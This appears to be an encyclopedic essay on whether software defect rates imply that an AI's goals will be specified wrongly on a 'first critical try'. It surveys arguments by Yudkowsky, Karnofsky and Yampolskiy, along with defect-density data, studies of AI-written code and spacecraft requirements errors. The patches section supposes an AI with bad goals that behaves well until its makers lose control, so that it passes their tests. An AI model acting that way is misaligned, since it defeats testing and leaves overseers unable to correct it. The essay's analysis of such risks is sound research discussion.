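# Software defect rates and the odds of specifying an AI's goals correctly the first time

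## The argument from software defects to AI goals

Large computer programs almost always contain mistakes. Programmers expect this, so they test and repair their programs, often for years after release. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that because people rarely get complex software right without testing and repair, they will also rarely give a very capable AI system the right goals when a serious mistake would allow no repair. Versions of this argument go back at least to 2000. Both researchers who hope to build such systems carefully and people who want nobody to build them have used it.

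### Terms

A *defect*, also called a fault or a bug, is a mistake in a program's requirements, design or code that can make the system do something unwanted. A *failure* is an occasion on which the running system does something unwanted. A program can carry a defect for years without a failure because nobody creates the conditions that trigger it. Stephen Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* examines very simple abstract computers, Turing machines with three internal states and two symbols, as programs for adding one to a number. One of them works for every input from 0 to 14 but fails at 15. The defect is there from the start, but a tester who stopped at 14 would not have found it.

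Failures of larger systems can be expensive. Scientific American's *Dealing with the unexpected* recounts how, on June 4, 1996, part of the European rocket Ariane 5's navigation system shut down under conditions it could not handle, and the rocket crashed.

A *requirements error* is a mistake or gap in the statement of what a system should do, as opposed to a mistake in carrying the statement out. *Moths to the Flame* describes an automatic landing system with two parts, one that kept the plane on a guidance beam and one that cut the engine just above the runway. In the first live test, the engine cut out a few meters up, and the plane began to sink and lost the beam. The beam-following part then applied power again, and the plane crashed into the ground. Each part did its job, but the designers had missed how the two would interact. A programmer's account in *If you are assuming Software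 works well you are dead* describes most everyday defects as similar. It says that sorting functions almost never fail to sort, but that code resting on a wrong assumption about its surroundings is very common. This is one person's impression and is not based on a count.

*Goal specification* means everything developers do to determine what an AI system pursues, whether they write an objective down or instill one by training. In training, a *reward function* scores the system's behavior and so shapes what it learns to do. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, mention a soccer-playing program that was rewarded for possession of the ball and learned to touch the ball repeatedly. The scoring rule worked as written, so this was a requirements error, like the one in the landing system. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) explicitly treats the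 safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a task for requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. It criticizes the AI safety literature for never having described the problem that way.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The estimate can depend heavily on which class is chosen. *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports an estimate by Hales that commercial software contains about one bug per hundred lines of code, and perhaps one per 10,000 lines when programmers are very careful. A new program of 10,000 lines would therefore be estimated to have a hundred defects if it is classed as commercial software, but only one if it is classed as very careful software.

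### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Complex software contains defects when people first run it.
2. The goal specification of a powerful AI is at least as complex as such software, and people are no better at writing it.
3. Some defects in a goal specification would lead to catastrophe.
4. On the *first critical try*, the first time an AI's good behavior depends on its goals alone and a failure could not be undone, nobody gets to repair those defects.
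5. So the first critical try will probably fail.

The premise about software rests on defect counts and the records of past projects. It is the best supported of the four premises, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it.

The comparison between goals and software is much less secure. It starts as an analogy, and the direct evidence for it has to come from watching people write objectives for AI systems and seeing how often the objectives turn out wrong. MIRI (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that generally intelligent systems will tend to be complex and adaptive. That is a claim about the whole system, though, and a complicated machine can have a simple goal. MIRI's own comparison is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory condition takes a sentence to state. Defenders of the argument have to add that what people want from a general AI is nothing like checkmate,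 and that is a claim about human values more than about software. (Whether a trained system's goals resemble a program at all is a further dispute.)

The evidence for the premise about catastrophe consists of smaller failures and theory about what very capable systems would do, because no such catastrophe has happened. The premise that there will be a critical try with no chance of repair is a forecast about how AI development will go, and defect statistics are not evidence for or against it.

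Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow without estimates of how many defects survive until the critical try and how likely each one is to be fatal. A hundred defects that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster create a combined risk of about one in ten thousand. Three independent defects that each have an even chance create a combined risk of seven in eight.

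Writers differ over what share of defects in an AI's goals would be fatal, so the argument has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, any defect is fatal, so success requires perfection, which people have not achieved in software. In the weak form, only some defects are fatal and irreversible. The weak form is easier to believe, but defect rates alone are not enough to establish it, because most software is useful despite its defects.

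### Recoverable and nonrecoverable errors

The distinction between the two forms appears in an early exchange on the subject. In September 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), told readers of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that in designing a friendly AI "One gets it right the first time." A participant who signed as Zero Powers asked who had ever gotten anything right the first time. In his reply, *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) conceded that zero errors was an improbable goal, although he had once written a big module, around 60K of C++ code, that compiled and ran without a hitch. But he wrote that zero *nonrecoverable* errors "should be doable". He argued that programmers could go back in and correct the AI while it was stupid, and that once it was smart it could recognize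 errors for itself.

This attacks the no-repair premise, since the AI would repair itself. But a smart system might recognize that its goals differ from what its makers intended and still have no reason to change them. Yudkowsky's message had allowed for this in a way, since he expected the AI to recover from its programmers' mistakes because it would be their friend. For that to work, though, the part of the design that makes it a friend has to be right already.

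Yudkowsky (2001) worked on that part the following year in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He first described an AI that does the friendly thing even if all its programmers are wrong about what that is, and he was explicit that this was an ideal rather than a design. According to a later summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the design that followed had one mechanism to let the AI recover from errors in its top-level goals and another to let it recover from errors in the first mechanism, or even in the basic architecture of its goal system. If this worked, people would have less to get right at the outset, which would be a real gain. But somebody would still have to write the correcting mechanism, and an error that disabled correction would be nonrecoverable.

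### Patches, proofs and practice

By 2010, online debates about AI had turned to software patches. Optimists pointed out that software companies ship working programs even though a random jumble of code is far easier to produce. Pessimists answered that companies test their products and repair them after release, whereas a general AI would be the last program that humans write and run unsupervised, with no patches afterwards. The optimists replied that real technology develops over decades, that engineers can test complex systems in pieces, at small scale or in virtual environments, and that people would need patching to build intelligent machines in the first place.

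The best answer to this was that an AI with bad goals would have an incentive to behave well until its makers lost control of it, and so would pass the tests. If that is right, software defect rates understate the risk of missing an error in an AI's goals, because testers may overlook an ordinary defect, but their testing doesn't make it less likely to appear.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the argument against the Singularity Institute, which had been making it. The institute hoped to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals before anyone built a powerful AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its formal argument that the design was safe. He still put the chance of a disastrous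 outcome above 90 percent. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still prove schemes secure and later find that the proof or the formal definition of "secure" was wrong. Karnofsky added that the AI's values might be implemented correctly but be catastrophic in themselves, or that the AI might have good values and a flawed model of the world. His argument rested on a general intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops.

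Cryptography is a better reference class here than commercial software because its practitioners are careful, write proofs, and expect attack. But Karnofsky gave no count of how often such proofs fail, and he said he had no tight argument for his figure. He thought developers should build "tools", programs that, like Google Maps, display a recommended action without carrying it out, so that people could keep checking and correcting. He did not conclude that disaster is likely whatever people do.

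In *Learning to get things right first time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that this is difficult and asked whether people could get better at it. He proposed training programmers to write or edit bug-free code without testing it. They would analyze the code closely and have one chance to submit it. Companies might pay for the training, or teams might compete for prizes. He chose software because hard programming problems are easy to generate and success is simple to assess, and he mentioned the space shuttle's code standards as a sign that high reliability is possible.

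Several commenters thought Cotton-Barratt was training the wrong skill. An experienced programmer objected that people cannot write bug-free formal requirements for anything nontrivial, so flawless code would only reproduce the flaws in the requirements. Another commenter thought formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its written specification, could largely deal with coding defects but would not settle whether the specification captures what people value. Cotton-Barratt replied that he expected the danger to come from "a failure to specify the right things in a complex scenario" rather than from bugs in the usual sense. He thought this problem was similar enough to programming for practice at one to help with the other. He agreed that there were important differences, and neither he nor the commenters gave evidence on how far the skill would carry over.

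A third objection was that engineers already know how to handle one-shot problems by building a simulation and iterating inside it, as the designers of missile defenses do. Cotton-Barratt called this a pretty good strategy for getting something right the first time, but no reason to think that getting it right the first time was unnecessary. However, if developers can rehearse the critical try, how often untested software works is no longer the relevant base rate.

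One commenter suspected that coding errors would mostly produce an AI that crashes or talks nonsense, which would be no threat to anyone. Only a defect that leaves the system capable and changes its goals can cause the harm the argument predicts. Any estimate that starts from the total number of defects has to be lowered to account for this.

### Yampolskiy's version

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended the strong form for a decade. His 2016 paper with Spellchecker lists past AI failures, including a 1983 early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. The list leaves out failures caused by hacking and gives only the first occurrence of each kind. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalize from it: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail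 to do X." They expect a general AI to show all the failures of narrow systems, and new ones, because it could do everything those systems do.

The list is weak support for so broad a rule. It has 16 entries, ten of them from 2015 and 2016, and the paper finds an exponential trend in it, but the number of AI systems in use and press interest in them were also growing. The list does not show how many systems ran without trouble, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. It also counts a Go program's loss of a single game in a match against a world champion alongside a fatal car accident. Almost anything fails "eventually", so the rule does not settle whether a system will fail on the first critical try.

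The argument depends on its next step, which concerns the consequences of failure. After an ordinary security breach, people change their passwords and improve the system. The paper argues that with a general AI there is only one chance, and the superintelligence is either under control or not. It grants that software engineers can normally find and fix the most serious errors by repeated testing, but argues that releasing an almost finished superintelligence to trial users would be a bad idea and that only one test run would ever be possible. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, states the resulting standard: cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety has to reduce it to zero, which is unachievable.

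In the later *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) qualifies this argument by allowing that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems, though only one at the hardest, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also grants that very simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, can be completely verified. But he is stricter about existential risks, for which he holds that partial safety does not exist. The preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), states that a single bug "would negate any safety guarantee", including a defect that arises after the design is finished, for instance from a short circuit.

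That claim is true of guarantees, because a proof of safety with one false step proves nothing. But a system without a guarantee may still be safe, as Wolfram's small machine is for anyone who never enters 15. The strong form of the argument holds only if the system itself is unsafe whenever the guarantee fails.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy summarized the argument by asking what the chances are of creating the most complex software ever "on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it at zero bugs for a hundred years or more. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a system that does something unintended to one that destroys civilization. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportionate to capability, so present systems do only the harm they are able to do when they fail, while a system able to affect all of humanity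 would do harm on that scale. His answer gives an upper limit on the damage from a failure but does not show that a typical failure comes near it. The many times people have tricked chatbots into unintended behavior suggest that most failures do not.

A system that works on its first day could still fail over the next hundred years. With a one percent chance of fatal failure each year, it has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Yampolskiy emphasized this problem most on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026. He compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine" that must never fail, and doubted that this is "a property of complex software systems". He said some colleagues find the claim too obvious to state because everyone knows there is no safe software, while others expect AI to help them make AI safe.

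*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the premises of such reasoning from interviews on Fridman's podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy's case depends on an unstated premise that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. The paper compares his position with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual, iterative development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. The two men agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether failures are recoverable, so better defect statistics would not bring them closer to agreement.

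### The outside view

Later forum discussions call this an *outside view* argument, meaning one that judges a project by the base rate of outcomes for similar projects and sets aside its own details for the moment. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* starts from a list of "lethalities", or reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, and focuses on the need to get an AI's goals right on the first critical try. The post calls this "a powerful outside view argument" because software very rarely works on the first test, and adds that machine learning makes the problem worse because it is poorly suited to formal verification.

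The reference class in that sentence is probably wrong. A first test is the first time anyone runs a program, whereas a first critical try would come after years of running, testing and correcting earlier systems, and perhaps the same system in safer settings. Critics have complained that the argument treats having no second attempt after a failure as if it meant having had no chance to experiment beforehand. The better comparison is with software that has been heavily tested and then runs in live conditions for the first time, like the landing system in *Moths to the Flame*.

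Testing helps only to the extent that the tests resemble real conditions. The same post lists a second lethality, which is that whatever developers achieve in safe conditions has to carry over to very different, dangerous conditions. Wolfram's machine passes fifteen tests in a row, from 0 to 14, and fails the sixteenth. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* grants that the non-critical tries would provide some data and asks whether it would be enough.

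## How many defects finished software contains

Software still contains defects after people have tested, repaired and released it. Published counts mostly lie between a few hundredths of a defect and ten defects per thousand lines of code, so a program of a million lines might have anywhere from a few dozen to ten thousand. The counts vary partly because some people worked more carefully than others and partly because they counted defects differently. Nearly all the figures describe software late in testing or already in use, which is a closer match for a first critical try than software at an earlier stage.

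### Counting defects and measuring size

Nobody can count all the defects in a large program, so researchers count the ones found by reading the code, running tests, applying an automatic checker or waiting for users to complain. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2011), Capers Jones, a consultant who began measuring software quality at IBM in the 1970s, adds the defects that developers find before release to those that customers report in the first 90 days afterwards. The developers' share of the total is the *defect removal efficiency*. If developers found 90 defects and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90 percent. This measure omits defects that first cause trouble after the 90 days. Another benchmarking group stops counting after 30 days, and so reports higher efficiencies.

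Researchers compare programs of different sizes by *defect density*, the number of defects divided by the program's size. They usually measure size in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). Jones prefers the *function point*, which measures what a program does for its users, regardless of its length. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, he objects that counting lines penalizes high-level languages, which need fewer lines to do the same work.

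Counting defects per thousand lines can make the program with fewer defects look worse. In a made-up case, two teams write the same program, and each leaves 20 defects in the requirements and design. The first team needs 10,000 lines and makes 10 coding mistakes. The second uses a more compact language, needs 2,000 lines and makes 2 coding mistakes. The second program has fewer defects, 22 against 30, but it has 11 per thousand lines and the first has only 3. Counting defects per function point ranks the two correctly, because both programs do the same things for their users and so have the same number of function points. But a computer can count lines, while counting function points takes a trained person's judgment, and most independent studies use lines.

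### Jones's averages

Jones gives approximate US averages for 2011 from more than 13,000 projects. "Documents" are user manuals and similar material, and "bad fixes" are new defects that programmers introduce while repairing old ones.

| Origin | Defects per function point | Share of all defects | Removed before release | Delivered per function point | Share of delivered defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
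| Requirements | 1.00 | 20% | 77% | 0.23 | 31% |
| Design | 1.25 | 25% | 85% | 0.19 | 25% |
| Coding | 1.75 | 35% | 95% | 0.09 | 12% |
| Documents | 0.60 | 12% | 80% | 0.12 | 16% |
| Bad fixes | 0.40 | 8% | 70% | 0.12 | 16% |
| Total | 5.00 | 100% | 85% | 0.75 | 100% |

Coding mistakes are initially the largest group, at 35 percent of all defects, but they make up only 12 percent of the defects that reach customers. The share of requirements errors rises from 20 percent to 31 percent. A mistaken goal for an AI system is a requirements error, so if any of these removal rates applies to AI, it is the 77 percent rate for requirements errors rather than the 95 percent rate for coding mistakes.

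Projects vary widely around these averages. Jones has seen about 2 defects per function point in some small projects and about 7 in some large ones, and removal efficiencies from below 80 percent to about 99 percent. Removing 99 percent of 2 defects leaves 0.02 per function point in the delivered software, while removing 80 percent of 7 leaves 1.4, a seventyfold difference, although these extremes need not occur together.

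Outsiders cannot check these numbers, because Jones's database is private and he publishes averages without the data for individual projects. The sample is also unlikely to be typical. He writes that most companies do not measure the cost of repairing their defects, and those that keep good records probably produce better software. But Jones has also worked as an expert witness in lawsuits over bad software, which may have added worse projects to the sample. It is hard to say whether the software in it is better or worse than average.

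### A worked example

Jones illustrates the process with an imaginary application of 1,000 function points that starts with 5,000 defects. It goes through four common kinds of testing. Unit tests check small pieces of code separately, function tests check features, regression tests check that changes have not broken what used to work, and system tests check the whole application. He assumes that 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect.

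Unit tests find 38 percent of the 5,000 defects, or 1,900. Repairing them creates 133 new ones, so 5,000 − 1,900 + 133 = 3,233 remain. Jones's published table has 2,967 because it subtracts the 133 new defects instead of adding them. The same error appears in its figures for regression and system testing, and its function-test sum omits the new defects.

| Stage | Share found | Defects left, as published | Defects left, corrected |
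|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unit test | 38% | 2,967 | 3,233 |
| Function test | 40% | 1,780 | 2,030 |
| Regression test | 35% | 1,114 | 1,369 |
| System test | 42% | 613 | 835 |

The corrected total is therefore about 835 delivered defects, over a third more than the published 613. Jones classes 18 percent of delivered defects as high-severity, which would be about 150 here. The removal efficiency, as he defines it, hardly changes, falling from the 85 percent he reports to about 84 percent.

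His second example is a careful project of the same size. It starts with 4,500 defects, and only 3.5 percent of its repairs go wrong. Before any testing, groups of engineers formally inspect the design and code and find 85 percent of the defects. The tests that follow are slightly better than in the first project. Jones adds the bad fixes correctly at the inspection stage but not afterwards, so his table ends with 76 delivered defects instead of about 91. Without the inspections, the same tests would leave about 508, so the inspections account for most of the difference between the two projects.

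These numbers are assumed, not measured on a real project, and the result depends on how often repairs go wrong. Jones puts the rate of bad fixes at a fraction of 1 percent for an expert working on simple code and above 25 percent for a novice working on a complicated module. At 25 percent, the first project would ship with about 1,260 defects. In one lawsuit he describes, a vendor failed four times over nine months to fix a single bug in a financial package, adding new bugs each time. The fifth attempt worked, but a vendor limited to one attempt would have left the package with the original bug and new ones.

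More testing of the same kind reduces defects slowly. If each further stage found 40 percent of the remaining defects, the first project would need about 15 more stages to get from 835 defects to below one. That estimate is optimistic, since similar tests tend to miss similar defects.

### Densities in published records

Other researchers have published defect densities for particular systems. *Technology Infusion of CodeSonar into the Space Network Ground Segment (RII07)* (Benson, 2008) examines ground-station code at NASA, and *The Software Product Assurance Metrics Study* (Bush, 1989) compiles records from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) covers two releases of a telephone switching system. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*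 (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeats that study on newer software and compares the results with those of the original and an earlier repetition. *Defect Patterns and Structural Properties in a Mature Well-Specified Software System* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2008) analyzes a library of mathematical routines with 30 years of defect records.

| Software | What the study counted | Defects per thousand lines |
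|---|---|---|
| NASA ground stations, two components | Warnings from an automatic checker that looked real | 1.18 |
| JPL flight software | Problem reports from system testing onward | 8.6 |
| JPL ground software | Problem reports from system testing onward | 2.1 |
| Telephone switching, two releases | Faults in site tests and the first year of use | 0.27 and 0.63 |
| Consumer telecom products, three projects | Faults in site tests and the first months of use | 0.03 to 0.07 |
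| Mobile switching, five releases | Faults in site tests only | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| Mathematical library | Defects recorded over 30 years | 4.9 (executable lines only) |

Most of these figures fall between Hales's two estimates of 10 bugs per thousand lines for commercial software and 0.1 for very careful work. The Space Shuttle's flight software got down to roughly the lower estimate. But the rows measure different things, so ranking the systems by them would be a mistake.

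The NASA figure comes from static analysis, in which a tool searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The code was already in operation and served missions such as the Space Station and the Hubble telescope. Benson counted 585 warnings as real defects, including an assumed 64 of the 189 warnings that the maintainers could not classify. The density would be 1.05 if none of the 189 were real and 1.44 if all of them were. Leaving blank lines and comments out of the program's size raises the density from 1.18 to 1.88.

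Benson also chose these two components because they had caused an outsized share of lost service, so the rest of the system may well have fewer defects. But a tool that examines only code cannot find errors in the requirements. Only 59 of the 585 defects, about 10 percent, were urgent, meaning that they could corrupt data or reset a processor under specific conditions. That is somewhat below Jones's 18 percent for high-severity defects. Both figures favor the weak form of the argument about AI goals, in which only some defects are dangerous.

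At JPL, Bush and her colleagues interviewed more than 150 people to reconstruct 15 years of records. JPL's flight software appears four times as defective as its ground software, although it had to meet much stricter standards. Bush suspected that missing records explained the difference, because projects repeatedly told her team that they had fixed defects in ground software without recording them. Within the Voyager project alone, ground software had 0.27 defects per thousand lines in code written before launch and 6.43 in code written between launch and the Saturn encounter. JPL had no standard definition of a defect, and Bush treated all her counts as lower bounds. Benson cites another JPL case study that found 12 defects per thousand lines in the laboratory's ground software, almost six times Bush's figure.

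The telecom studies offer a partial check on Jones, because they count faults both before and after release. In the system that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, testers found about 6 faults per thousand lines before release, or 90 to 96 percent of all the faults found. For the five later releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the share was between 62 and 92 percent. Jones's average of 85 percent is within that range. The match is loose, though, because these studies leave out faults that developers caught before testing began, and they count faults found during a trial installation at the customer's site as "after release".

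The mathematical library is the most interesting case for the argument about AI. Its routines carry out procedures that mathematicians have already defined in exact notation, so Hopkins and Hatton consider it effectively free of the problems that vague requirements cause. It still accumulated 4.9 defects per thousand executable lines, about 1,300 in all, so exact specifications did not prevent mistakes in implementing them. The figure is higher than the telecom figures at least partly because people used the library and reported its defects for three decades rather than one year. Unlike Jones, Hopkins and Hatton made their raw data public.

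### Defects cluster in a few modules

Most of a program's defects are in a small share of its modules, the separate units that make it up. In Fenton and Ohlsson's switching system, the worst 20 percent of modules contained 60 percent of the faults that testers found before release. Those modules held only 30 percent of the code, so size alone does not explain the concentration. In the eight projects and releases of the two later studies, the worst 20 percent of modules contained between 63 and 80 percent of the faults. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports a median of about 80 percent across many environments, and that about half of all modules have no defects. The harm from defects is even more concentrated. In nine IBM products, 0.3 percent of the defects caused about 90 percent of the downtime.

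It is hard to predict which modules will be most defect-prone, even from their size. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, a module's length was only weakly related to its number of faults. In the NASA code, the two smallest components had around three times the defect density of the two largest.

Test results are a better guide, but not a dependable one. Modules with many faults in one round of testing usually had many in the next, but it is less clear whether they also had many after release. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93 percent and 77 percent of the faults found in testing were in modules that had none after release. So the modules that looked worst in testing mostly had no faults after release, perhaps because testers had worked on them hardest. Both later studies found the opposite, with at most 36 percent of the faults found in testing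 in modules that had none after release.

Because defects cluster, multiplying an average density by the size of one small piece of software can mislead. Suppose the part of an AI system that specifies its goals took 500 lines. At NASA's 1.18 defects per thousand lines, it would have about 0.6 defects on average. But it might be among the half of modules that are clean or the few that have many defects, and the average doesn't show which.

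### Code written by AI

AI systems now write a large share of new code, so human defect rates may no longer be the relevant ones. Measurements published in 2026 show fairly similar defect rates for AI and human code, though results differ on which is higher. Most of these measurements cover code from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do better.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring defect density in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They found AI-written code by looking for comments in which programmers credited a tool such as ChatGPT, and matched it with older human code from the same projects. An automatic checker raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. Many alerts were for code that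 was merely untidy: unused or ineffective code accounted for 45 percent of the alerts in the AI code and 51 percent in the human code. Although the AI code had fewer alerts, it was slightly more likely to need a fix in the next 90 days.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked 302,600 AI-written changes and found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89 percent were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it malfunction. The issues were clustered here too. There were 1.6 per change on average, but at most about 15 percent of any one assistant's changes introduced any, so the faulty changes must have averaged around ten or more. Nearly a quarter of the issues remained in the latest version of the software. The study did not compare these changes with human-written ones.

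Checkers can miss what the code leaves out. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, had AI models write versions of 787,562 functions that humans had already written. The AI versions were about half as long, partly because they omitted error handling and unusual cases. A count of suspicious lines will not include a missing check, because it is not on any line. Most of the models were old, such as GPT-3.5. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 still produced defects on about two thirds of 600 tasks, but those tasks came from a set that Improta and colleagues had selected for being prone to defects, so this is not the model's normal rate.

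Other studies follow changes after programmers have accepted them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 3.68 percent of AI agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34 percent of human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 changes by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents introduced bugs about as often as people or less often, though most of the differences were not significant.

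*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) has a result that looks much better for AI, but it covers only the bugs that people fixed. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made about 70 percent of the fixes to its own changes, and a count of human fixes would miss all of those.

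The choice of measure can even change whether a product looks reliable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that programmers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, which suggests that Codex was unusually reliable. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, using data from the same collection of changes, found that Codex needed follow-up fixes more often than any of the other four agents. Their definition of a fix matters just as much. When they counted every later bug fix that touched the same file, 22.9 percent of the agents' changes seemed to have needed one. When they counted only fixes that corrected the earlier change, the figure fell to 4.5 percent.

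## Errors in what the software was asked to do

Jones's averages suggest that developers catch a smaller share of their requirements errors than of their coding mistakes, but outsiders cannot check his data. Other researchers trace recorded failures back to the mistakes behind them. Much of this research concerns spacecraft, whose operators file a report whenever the craft does something unexpected. In the studies that give a count, gaps in the requirements account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the software problems. In most of these cases, nobody had said what the software should do in a situation that later came up.

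### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at JPL and Iowa State University, traced the causes of 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo missions to the outer planets. Engineers had found the errors late in development, when they joined the parts of each system and tested the whole. According to acolyer's summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors, together 54 percent of the total, were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

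Lutz traced each fault in the program back to the human error that produced it, then looked for a flaw in the way people worked that had made the error likely. Suppose the fault is a command that uses an instrument before it has warmed up. The human error might be a programmer's belief that the instrument is ready at once, and the flaw in the process might be that the hardware team never wrote down the warm-up time.

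About half of the safety-related faults (52 percent for Voyager and 47 percent for Galileo) were in functions that existed but did not do what the requirements specified. In other cases programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was plausible, or had made the software interact wrongly with another component. Some faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, and 73 percent of these were safety-related, so a wrong value was more likely to be dangerous than the average error.

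Most of the mistakes came from people failing to recognize or understand a requirement. Faults in the interfaces between components were the exception, and came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognizing requirements involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Lutz concluded that dangerous errors tend to start in the requirements, and harmless ones more often in the design.

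That finding affects the weak form of the argument about AI goals, in which only some defects are dangerous. Jones and Benson both put the share of severe defects below a fifth. If requirements errors are more dangerous than other defects, as they were on these two missions, a fifth is too low an estimate for mistakes in an AI's goals. But engineers found all 209 dangerous errors in Lutz's study by testing, before anyone depended on the software.

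Lutz also cited software safety specialist Nancy Leveson's list of assumptions about control systems that are often false. Among them are that the specification is correct, that designers can predict the conditions in which the software will run, and that they can say in advance what it should do in all of them. Lutz recommended formal specifications, although these can also contain errors. The other recommendation was "defensive design", in which engineers assume that the other requirements will be incomplete and add requirements for input checks and for a response to unexpected conditions.

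### Requirements added after launch

Lutz later studied spacecraft in flight. For *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), she and Ines Carmen Mikulski of JPL examined 189 reports of critical anomalies, meaning unexpected behavior that put a mission at serious risk, from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Of these reports, 44 concerned changes to the software on board. Fifteen involved changes only to the code, nine involved changes to the design, and eleven involved new requirements. The other nine were mostly reports that the researchers could not yet classify and corrections to earlier patches.

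None of the eleven new requirements corrected an existing one, which surprised Lutz and Mikulski. Seven dealt with rare events. Drifting debris interfered with one spacecraft's ability to work out its position. On another, both units of a redundant pair failed, and a queue of messages overflowed. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned.

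Lutz and Mikulski took this as a sign that testing had removed most requirements errors before launch. But a gap in the requirements is also a requirements error. The seven rare events clearly exposed gaps, though failing to plan for a particular broken panel is less clearly an error. If gaps are counted, requirements errors caused between 16 and 25 percent of the software changes, and mistakes in the code alone caused 34 percent.

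The missing requirements concerned such subtle or unlikely circumstances that Lutz and Mikulski found it difficult to see how better work during development could have prevented these changes. In six of the eleven cases, however, the spacecraft had already protected itself, for instance by entering a "safe mode", in which it suspends normal work and waits for help. It could do so because its designers had prepared for events they had not specifically foreseen. This protection depends on the software detecting that something is wrong, and an AI successfully pursuing a faulty goal might not detect anything wrong.

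The study counts changes people made after an anomaly, so it will tend to miss an error that destroys a spacecraft before anyone can identify it. NASA lost two of the seven spacecraft in the study, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander.

In a second paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), Lutz and Mikulski compared the same 189 reports with 326 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers. This time they also counted misunderstood requirements and gaps that operators covered by changing their procedures.

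| Problem and response | Rover tests | Seven spacecraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement, added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| Missing requirement, added to operators' procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, explained in the documents | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 of 326 (20%) | 25 of 189 (13%) |

In the cases of misunderstanding, the software met its requirements but still surprised people. One tester expected a component to reject commands that arrived while it was switched off, but the component carried them out when it restarted. In another case, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover.

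The count for the rovers grew as testing went on. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that 46 of the 218 test anomalies concerning the flight software, or 21 percent, involved missing or incomplete requirements. Each rover had only one chance to land. Both landed successfully in January 2004 and began exploring, even though the software had dozens of gaps when testing began. Two landings are far too few to give a success rate.

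### Aerospace incidents since 1962

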